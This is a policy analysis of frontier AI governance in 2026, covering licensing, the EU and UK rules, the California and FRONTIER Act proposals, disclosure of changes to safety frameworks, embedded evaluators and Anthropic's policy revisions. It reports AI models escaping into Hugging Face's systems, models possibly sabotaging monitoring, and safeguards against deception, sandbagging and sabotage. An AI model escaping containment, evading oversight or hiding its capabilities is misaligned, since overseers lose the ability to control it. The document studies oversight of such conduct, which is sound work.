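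Conner (2026) describes the outcome as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, and gives a longer version of the argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner argues that no single step created a licence, but that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, and OpenAI gave way two weeks later. Observers on the right had reached a similar conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, is by an author who had predicted, when Trump signed the order, that the voluntary programme would really be compulsory.

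The White House rejects this description. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had received a green light, an official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". Trump's order bars the use of its frontier-model provisions to create a mandatory licence. Another article in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress, and that the courts would quickly have blocked any attempt.

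That legal point is sound, but it also shows why officials might prefer an informal system, since a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge in court. "Licensing" is close to literally true for Fable and Mythos, because the Commerce Department's power works by imposing a licence requirement. Whether it is true for GPT-5.6 depends on what would have happened if OpenAI had refused, which was never tested. The administration had acquired much of the practical power of a licensing authority without the published criteria and right of appeal that normally come with one.

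The White House finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that only participating companies, such as Google, Meta and Nvidia, could see the details. Conner noted in October that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. Secrecy also makes favouritism possible. Conner imagines an administration approving one political party as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other.

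Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework left out open models. A policy adviser told Axios that the framework was never the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. This leaves a considerable gap, because Anthropic had found that Kimi K2.7, an earlier model in the series, could write the exploit that helped bring about the June directive.

American policy in the summer of 2026 was stricter in practice than the Biden order Trump had repealed, which made developers report on their models but did not keep any of them off the market.

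### Europe's threshold and its delayed rules

ChatGPT surprised the European Union while it was still writing the AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 draft regulated systems according to their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Governments had started to discuss such models before ChatGPT appeared, but its success turned a technical amendment into one of the main disputes of the negotiations. ChatGPT is a large part of the reason the final Act, in force since August 2024, includes duties for general-purpose models and stricter ones for those with "systemic risk".

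The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is capable enough to pose a systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if it is equally capable. It can amend the threshold as technology changes, unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

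This power matters because a fixed threshold becomes looser for some models and stricter for others over time. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today will need about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years and will no longer trigger the presumption. V3 was already at about a third of the threshold in 2024. At the same time, developers' larger budgets push an increasing number of ordinary models above the threshold.

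The Commission's first known response to Mythos was to negotiate with Anthropic for access to the model. It confirmed on 1 June 2026 that they had reached an agreement, according to PPC Land. The best-known change to the Act that summer eased its deadlines and had little to do with frontier models. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the duties for high-risk systems. One group of duties moved from 2 August 2026 to December 2027. The other, for AI built into regulated products, moved by a year to August 2028.

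The delay loosened the rules, and the Commission gave practical reasons for it. Technical standards were late, some countries had not set up their authorities, and companies complained about the cost. European leaders had also been worrying about competitiveness since well before Mythos. These administrative and political pressures explain the delay well enough, and none of them amounts to a judgement that AI was advancing more slowly than expected.

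### From safety to security in Britain

The British government created its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech.

Politics explains the change better than test results do, since no particular result prompted it. Ministers announced it a few days after a summit in Paris, where Britain and the United States both declined to sign the final declaration, and a month after Britain published a plan for using AI to raise economic growth. Politics also better explains a similar change in the United States, where the government renamed its own AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025.

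The British change was a loosening for some risks but not others. It narrowed the institute's remit but kept the severe dangers that developers' safety frameworks cover, and it added a team on criminal misuse. The institute kept testing models and helped look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards before its release. A more important loosening was the government's delay in introducing the binding law on the most powerful models that the Labour Party promised before winning the 2024 election.

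### California and the FRONTIER Act

Governor Gavin Newsom of California changed position further than most politicians. In September 2024 he vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, arguing in part that a rule based on size would overlook smaller but equally dangerous systems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which he had requested, offered officials principles for writing laws. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a law mainly about transparency.

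On 18 November 2026, a report commissioned by Newsom said California should have the power to "cap" recursive self-improvement and to order an emergency shutdown if catastrophe were imminent. It also proposed independent monitors inside AI companies. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) connects the wider alarm to a report suggesting that AI had greatly sped up Anthropic's development, and to similar but less dramatic evidence from OpenAI.

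The proposals pass both tests for a capability surprise. Newsom had rejected a milder shutdown rule two years earlier, and a cap on self-improvement targets the capability in the news. The timing is less clear, because Anthropic had declared its AI research threshold met only eight days earlier, and a report of that kind takes longer than that to write. Newsom was about to leave office, so carrying out the proposals would fall to his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, who said he would start work on them with the legislature in January.

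One bill in Congress changed twice in response to events. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with bipartisan support. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that increase with the developer's size, including independent audits and incident reports. The bill was partly meant to set uniform national standards and avoid differing state laws.

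In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, pushed for the FRONTIER Act to include rules on containing models during testing. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) traces this directly to the escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems. On 19 November, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's original Democratic supporters, released a revised version that treats self-improvement as a separate category of catastrophic risk and makes the national rules a minimum standard.

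Events explain the new risk category and the push for containment rules. The proposed federal floor looks more like a shift in the old argument between Washington and the states, but it could matter just as much. Uniform federal standards might have overridden a Californian cap on AI self-improvement, whereas a floor would normally let a state set stricter rules. The floor and the cap are both still proposals, and Hashim and colleagues thought California was more likely than Congress to act within months.

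### The move to post-quantum cryptography

Governments moved much faster on encryption. They had known for decades that a large quantum computer could break the public-key methods that protect most internet traffic, and they had planned a gradual move to replacements. In 2022 the White House aimed to reduce most of this risk by 2035. The US standards agency, NIST, published the first main replacements in August 2024, and proposed phasing out the older methods between 2030 and 2035. These dates rested on forecasts about quantum computers rather than AI.

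On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch. Three days later, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reported that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. The companies had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public, but moved their own switch to the first half of 2027.

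The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that the discovery led American officials to urge more speed. This is about as direct as the evidence gets in any of these cases. No election or lobbying campaign offers a rival explanation, and the measure addresses exactly what the models had found. It was a tightening, though the NSA's statement only advised hurrying and did not by itself move the deadlines for everyone else.

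Hurrying to replace encryption makes sense even before anyone can break it, because an enemy can record messages now and read them later. Under a rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca, an organisation is already late if *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, where *x* is the number of years its data must stay secret, *y* is the number of years the switch takes, and *z* is the number of years until someone can break the old method. An agency with secrets that must last ten years and a switch that takes five needs fifteen years' warning. If a new result lowers the estimate of *z* from sixteen to twelve, the agency is three years behind.

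The agencies could also act quickly because they had already decided what to do. The replacement methods existed, and the NSA only had to ask for them sooner. In June, by contrast, officials who feared Fable had no agreed standard for judging whether a model was dangerous and no law written to deal with one, so they improvised with export controls.

AI has affected the replacements too. On 30 November Anthropic published results from an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, the family of methods behind two of the main new standards. One result was a much faster quantum attack on certain lattice problems. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, the Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the attack does not break the standards, but expected it to improve. The group still advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards, and NIST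 said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

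## How are changes disclosed, and who can check them?

Most of what the public knows about changes to safety frameworks comes from the developers. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish and justify material changes, and the EU has a similar rule for companies that sign its code of practice. Both rules apply to changes in the text, so a company can avoid them by reinterpreting an existing clause, as critics say OpenAI did in February 2026. A few outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI and see far more than the public does, but the companies limit what the evaluators can publish.

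### Where changes appear

| Channel | Example | What an outsider learns | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redline | Anthropic's version 2.2, May 2025 | Every changed word, but not the reason | With the new version |
| Changelog | Anthropic's version 3.0, February 2026 | The changes the developer chose to list, often with reasons | With the new version |
| Archive of former goals | Anthropic's Roadmap goal of launching "moonshot" security projects | Which goals are no longer current | After the goal changes |
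| Blog post | OpenAI's announcement of version 2, April 2025 | The main changes and the company's case for them | Usually the same day |
| Press briefing | OpenAI's account of its new safeguards, August 2026 | The company's explanation, with no text to check | Sometimes before any document |
| System card | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | How the developer applied its rules to one model | At release |
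| Share prospectus | Anthropic's AI research threshold, November 2026 | Facts the company could be sued for misstating | Before a share sale |

Redlines are the hardest to slant because they mark deletions whether or not the company wants to discuss them. Anthropic's page of policy updates lists redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but none for versions 2.0 and 3.0, which changed the most. A redline of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, but without one, readers had to rely on Anthropic's own changelog or compare the texts themselves.

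There is no redline for version 2.1 either, and the summary on the update page is incomplete. Anthropic described "minor updates" there, including a new commitment to re-evaluate its thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. It did not mention that this commitment replaced its promise to define each safety level's tests in advance.

Anthropic's October 2024 announcement of version 2.0, which *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* reproduces, was similarly upbeat, listing new capability thresholds and refined testing processes among the "key improvements". Anthropic was more open on the update page, where it admitted four lapses under the first policy. One was that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it make several attempts and keeping the best. Without them, a model can look safer than it is, and no outsider could have discovered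 the problem by reading the policy. OpenAI was less open in 2025 about making independent audits optional.

Press briefings leave the least to check. In August 2026, reporters heard that OpenAI's new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's later written account linked the pause in training to the incident, so its readers would have formed a different idea of the slowdown from the reporters.

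Disclosures in a prospectus have the strongest legal backing. Under US securities law, investors can sue a company if its registration statement contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact, and they generally don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. In November 2026, Anthropic announced in a prospectus that it had met its AI research threshold. But liability encourages companies to warn of every risk they can think of, because a warning protects them if the risk materializes. Anthropic's earlier statement that it "may imminently meet" the threshold was therefore weaker evidence than its later statement that it had.

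### What the law requires

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies its strictest rules to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. They must also avoid materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any developer under the strictest rules.

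The law puts no limit on what a developer may change, so a company can loosen its framework as long as it explains why. The law also doesn't define "material". Anthropic published its 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders even though it called the revision minor, but a company that sincerely considered such a change immaterial might think it didn't have to disclose it. The deadline runs from the date of the change, so a developer could weaken a rule, release a model under the weaker rule the next day, and publish its justification four weeks later. It would still have to publish a report on the model by the day of release.

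The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined. A signatory must reassess its safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework or its own compliance has become inadequate. Each version must have a number, a date and a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. The signatory must send the European Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming an update, but the public may get only a summary.

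European regulators therefore see a revision sooner and more completely than the public in either place. Europe's maximum fines are also much larger. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 faced its first public test about a month after it took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore the law.

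The dispute was over the rule on misaligned models in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. When a model is High in cybersecurity, the rule calls for safeguards against the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its capabilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before deploying GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the rule, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report released with the model, it had said that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded that the model lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. It said it had no definitive way to measure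 long-range autonomy.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said he did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group said that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

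OpenAI's reading makes some sense as policy, because a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to do serious harm on its own initiative. Its defence is weaker on how it handled uncertainty. In 2025 OpenAI applied the stricter safeguards to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence of a dangerous biological capability, but it treated autonomy as absent in GPT-5.3-Codex when it had no definitive test for it.

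A violation could have cost OpenAI millions of dollars, according to Nolan. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the dispute produced no public ruling at the time. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law's requirements are so light. A company can adopt any safety plan it likes and change it as needed, provided it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

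The 30-day rule did not apply because OpenAI had not modified its framework. OpenAI disclosed its interpretation sooner than the rule would have required, but only in a report on a single model. Anyone who consulted the framework itself would still have found the April 2025 wording. An unreasonable interpretation could still violate the separate duty to follow the framework, but the attorney general would have to bring a case, and OpenAI's interpretation stands until then.

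### Why OpenAI has two frameworks

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, less than four months after the dispute. OpenAI designates it, rather than the Preparedness Framework, as its official framework under SB 53. It is also the public summary of the framework that the EU Code requires. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates, and material updates go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. The company promises to publish the changes and its reasons for them within 30 days.

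The legal document is broader than the Preparedness Framework in some ways. It applies to incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, while the framework starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had stopped tracking in 2025. But OpenAI sets no capability tiers for manipulation and still argues that monitoring after release may be a better response than testing before it.

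The legal document's rules for the most dangerous models are looser than those in the Preparedness Framework. Its top cybersecurity tier has almost the same wording as the Framework's Critical threshold, but reaching that tier does not trigger a halt to development. OpenAI promises only that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and says it may approve continued development and internal use if the risk is acceptable.

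The promise to halt is therefore only in the voluntary document. OpenAI could delete the promise without changing the legal document, and could then argue that it owed California no justification. An accusation like the Midas Project's would probably also be harder to bring now, because the disputed rule is no longer in the framework that OpenAI presents to the state. The two documents aren't fully separate, though. OpenAI says that together they describe its practices, and it refers readers of the legal document to the Preparedness Framework for details of governance. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers statements outside the legal document.

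Companies have a respectable reason to keep two documents, since lawyers would advise them to promise less if every ambitious promise became enforceable. OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The drawback is that the public's strongest rights to an explanation apply to the less demanding document.

In August 2026 OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. The Hugging Face break-in had not triggered the law's disclosure rules, and neither had similar escapes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed days later. The public knew of the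 break-in because OpenAI had chosen to reveal it.

OpenAI's definition of an incident covered only models able to get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. A model that sabotaged OpenAI's own monitoring might not qualify, although the company separately asked for stronger protections against models that get around internal controls. The proposal, as Constantin describes it, would not have addressed the problem from February, because it did not cover how developers interpret their frameworks.

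### What employees can report

Reinterpretation is easiest to see from inside the company, because it happens when staff decide how to apply a rule. SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a violation of the law to the attorney general. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously within the company and update them monthly on the company's response. The protection doesn't extend to everyone who might notice a problem. For example, an engineer with no safety duties who sees a team skip a required test may not be covered.

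Anthropic has its own policy on reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and protecting those who report them. It updated this policy internally in February 2026, when it rewrote the RSP, and posted the new version on 24 March. The update added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal route is useful when a rule is ambiguous, because an employee who isn't sure what it means may hesitate to accuse anyone of breaking it. The public learns of these reports only if the company, the state or the employee discloses them.

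### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. He said their role would include verifying that the company kept its safety commitments, and compared them to supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people with company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto the evaluators' conclusions, but it can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

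Under the earlier, more restrictive terms, Anthropic could redact any part of METR's review of the section on misaligned models in the company's August risk report, or veto the whole review. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but did not alter its conclusions.

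In its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, published on 5 November, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk but not most of its best evidence for them, almost the reverse of the earlier review. This was probably due more to access than to the terms, since the earlier review drew only on Anthropic's internal risk report, while the November study used extensive confidential data. METR had the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to rely on METR's interpretation of it.

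On 27 November Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the missing material could speed up other developers, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material, but not to keep it from a committee that can read it in private. This answers Anthropic's objection well, because rival developers would learn nothing from a confidential reading unless someone leaked the material.

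Others doubt that METR is independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) points to METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, whereas bank supervisors have legal authority.

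The second objection is more serious. METR has criticised Anthropic publicly more than once, including over the February risk report, so its social ties have not kept it quiet. But nothing obliges Anthropic to let METR stay. Anthropic has also been selective about outside testing. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the company declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute in the same month that Amodei made his promise.

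### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Sam Altman also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They received narrower access than he had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

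Apollo Research argued in September that external evaluators should work inside AI companies. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that in the past, evaluators mostly tested finished models, shortly before release. The Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert their own safeguards or those of their successors.

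*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Apollo's publication terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The terms are stricter for what Apollo learns in conversation. If an engineer mentions that a team skipped a safety check, for example, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

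Assessors also have limited contact with staff. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. These limits matter especially for reinterpretation, since people are more likely to settle the meaning of a vague rule in conversation than in a formal document. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

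Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. It takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve the staff it sends. Transluce can ask for more access and will report publicly what OpenAI granted or refused. It will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about such models. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full, unredacted findings, including those results. The public will therefore learn least about the stage when models are used only internally, which is when the Hugging Face incident occurred.

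METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz thought this arrangement looked more like contract work than outside assessment, but he considered all four groups good choices. He thought OpenAI deserved credit for starting the programme voluntarily, though it had not kept Altman's promise.

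As OpenAI describes them, none of the four assignments is to check whether the company has followed its Preparedness Framework. The assessors may learn a lot about how its models behave and whether its safeguards work, but none of them is assigned to point out if OpenAI interprets another clause the way it did in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex.

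## Do the revisions reflect new evidence or competitive pressure?

The revisions reflect both new evidence and competitive pressure, sometimes within a single document. Between 2023 and 2026, Anthropic learned that its thresholds fitted real models badly, which is a good reason to rewrite the thresholds but a much weaker reason to drop the promise to pause. Anthropic dropped the promise mainly because rivals were unlikely to stop, though it had already considered reckless rivals when it made the promise.

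### Two explanations

According to the view that the revisions reflect new evidence, the first frameworks were guesses by people who had never tested a dangerous model, so it makes sense to revise them as results come in. Anthropic had hoped its policy would push its own staff to build safeguards and that other companies would copy it, and both largely happened. But its test results were too ambiguous to persuade governments to act.

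Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, sees that failure as partly a success, because voluntary policies let companies try out rules before governments make them law. In a passage reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that if precise thresholds written years in advance work badly, it is better to find out from a company's policy than from a statute.

On the pressure view, companies can weaken their commitments without learning anything new about AI, because safety work takes time and money and a company that does less of it can undercut one that does more. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a 2026 analysis of AI governance, argues that commitments tend to erode because a company that weakens its standards gives the others a market incentive to follow. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes an economic model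 by Fudenberg and Koh that treats the problem as a race, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low. A high risk rules that out, but the firms find it harder to hold back if they can hide their capabilities from each other.

In that model, competitive pressure outweighs safety concerns only while the danger is low. Evidence and pressure can therefore combine to cause a revision. If tests are too ambiguous to show that an AI system is dangerous, a company has little reason to risk falling behind.

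### The argument over version 3.0

Anthropic itself said that competition mattered. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The dispute is about whether Anthropic had promised to hold back even if competitors did not, and whether it was right to change its position.

Critics point to how Anthropic's staff used to describe the policy. In 2023 someone objected online that it did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the commitment to pause, and complained of "exceedingly lazy takes". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, recalls more than a dozen occasions on which employees said the policy bound Anthropic, as ropes bound Odysseus to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an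 AI governance researcher, argued that Anthropic had benefited from the impression that its commitments were binding. He said the company and its staff used them to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to regulate.

Anthropic's defenders reply that the promise was never unconditional, because the 2024 footnote let the company take rivals into account. Hubinger says he meant only that the policy stated its lines clearly, not that they would never change. Thomas adds that the early versions didn't explain what a "commitment" meant in a document that everyone expected Anthropic to amend.

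Mowshowitz answers that the footnote was much narrower, because it covered only dangers that a rival was already creating or about to create. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can be the first to cross a threshold. The critics have the stronger argument here, and Thomas concedes much of it. He says that the original text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 presented a "much more ironclad view" of the commitments than was justified, and that this showed poor judgement.

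There is more agreement that Anthropic should not have kept the promise. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but still wanted people to hold the company accountable for breaking its word. Williams and Freund compared three options: pausing and falling behind; keeping the promise and using its exception, which would have tempted Anthropic to understate its own contribution to the risk; or dropping the promise openly and offering something else. They preferred the third, although their first reaction to the new policy had been rather negative.

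They also found that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard. That was true of the policy, though the gap in the filters for contractors' chats was still open at the time. The finding counts against the idea that Anthropic was trying to escape requirements it already met. But the burdens it feared were still to come, at the levels that called for protection against states. A company under pressure could easily keep the safeguards it already had and drop its commitments to future ones, so the finding fits both explanations.

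Williams and Freund also suggested that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. Neither measure depends on what rivals do, and neither would have cost much. Neither competition nor any new evidence explains why Anthropic left them out.

They also argued that a company facing a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since done more of this, but not consistently. In October 2026, its leaked draft of a federal AI bill would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, did not think it clearly better than passing no bill.

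### A promise can be worth making but not worth keeping

A company might break a promise like this even if it had learned nothing unexpected. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a well-informed government with good intentions can do the same. They call a plan consistent if each step is still the best choice when the time comes to take it, given what has already happened. The best plan often fails this test. This problem, which economists call time inconsistency, arises because part of the plan's value comes from how people behave when they expect the government to follow it. Once they have acted, that benefit is secure and the government has less reason to continue.

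"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) includes the example of a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built houses. If people were sure that the government would never build dams there, they would stay away. But they know that once the houses exist, the government will want to protect them, so they build anyway and the government then builds the dams.

A promise to pause can fail in a similar way. Suppose a developer gains 10 units of benefit if people believe its promise, because their trust brings recruits, customers and patient regulators. It would lose 4 units by pausing if rivals pause too and 12 if they continue, and it thinks these outcomes are equally likely. It would lose 6 units by breaking a promise that people believed.

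| What the developer does | Trust gained | Expected cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses whatever rivals do | 10 | ½ × 4 + ½ × 12 = 8 | 2 |
| Pauses only if rivals do, but people expect it to pause anyway | 10 | ½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = 5 | 5 |
| Pauses only if rivals do, and people expect this | 3 | ½ × 4 = 2 | 1 |

A promise that the developer always keeps is worth making because it brings a net gain of 2 units. But if rivals continue, the developer already has its 10 units of trust, and it would lose 12 units by pausing but only 6 by breaking its word, so it breaks its word. People who expect this will trust it less from the start. In the last row, the developer gains only 3 units of trust from the promise and loses nothing by breaking it, because nobody expected it to do otherwise. It ends up with 1 unit, less than if it had been able to bind itself.

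Rivals also have less reason to stop if they expect a careful company to break its promise and keep developing AI as long as someone else does, just as people build on a flood plain when they expect a dam to protect it.

The numbers are invented, so they show that the temptation exists, not that Anthropic gave in to it. When rivals continue, the developer learns only which of two foreseen outcomes has occurred, which gives it no reason to think the promise was a mistake. To judge whether a revision reflects learning, it is therefore useful to ask whether the company, when it made the promise, could have foreseen its reason for changing course.

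Not all of Anthropic's reasons reflect new evidence. The company had already considered reckless rivals when it wrote the 2023 exception for emergencies, and Karnofsky, who later led the work on version 3.0, was recommending escape clauses in 2024. The ambiguity of capability tests is a much better example of new evidence, because Anthropic discovered how serious the problem was only by testing real models.

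Political change falls somewhere between new evidence and competitive pressure. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged what the environment for policy and coordination would be like by 2026. That may well be true, since governments were unusually interested in AI safety in 2023. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that people make commitments so that others can rely on them when conditions are unfavourable.

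### Adding to a risk that already exists

Anthropic's case for continuing also depends on marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made no sense to stop if others were going ahead and Anthropic was not "contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem". OpenAI and Google have clauses based on similar reasoning.

Suppose a careless company releases a model that creates a 2 percent risk of catastrophe. Four other companies then release models, and each adds one percentage point. Each can truthfully say that its addition is small, half of what the careless company caused, but together they raise the total from 2 to 6 percent. If society should have accepted 3 percent at most, the second of the four pushed the total past the limit, yet all four would have passed a test of marginal risk.

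The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares judging releases by marginal risk alone to the frog that doesn't notice the water getting hotter. It concludes that companies or regulators must first set a tolerable level of risk, and only then use marginal risk to judge individual releases. Chris Painter of METR raised a similar concern about version 3.0, warning that without a fixed threshold, the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

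The marginal-risk argument is sound when models are close substitutes. If anyone can download the careless company's model and get good advice on making a weapon, four more models that give the same advice add very little, and the total stays near 2 percent. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts this reasoning for models that only replicate what is already cheap and accessible. It also points out that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing alternatives, so a developer may assert that its model adds little risk without measuring it.

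The argument fails when each model is a separate source of danger. If the fear is that a model will escape its developer's control, a rival's unsafe model doesn't make anyone else's safer. With independent risks, the total in the example is

1 − 0.98 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 5.9 percent,

which is almost the full sum. Marginal-risk reasoning is therefore much better suited to Anthropic's threshold for known weapons than to its newer one for sabotage by AI systems.

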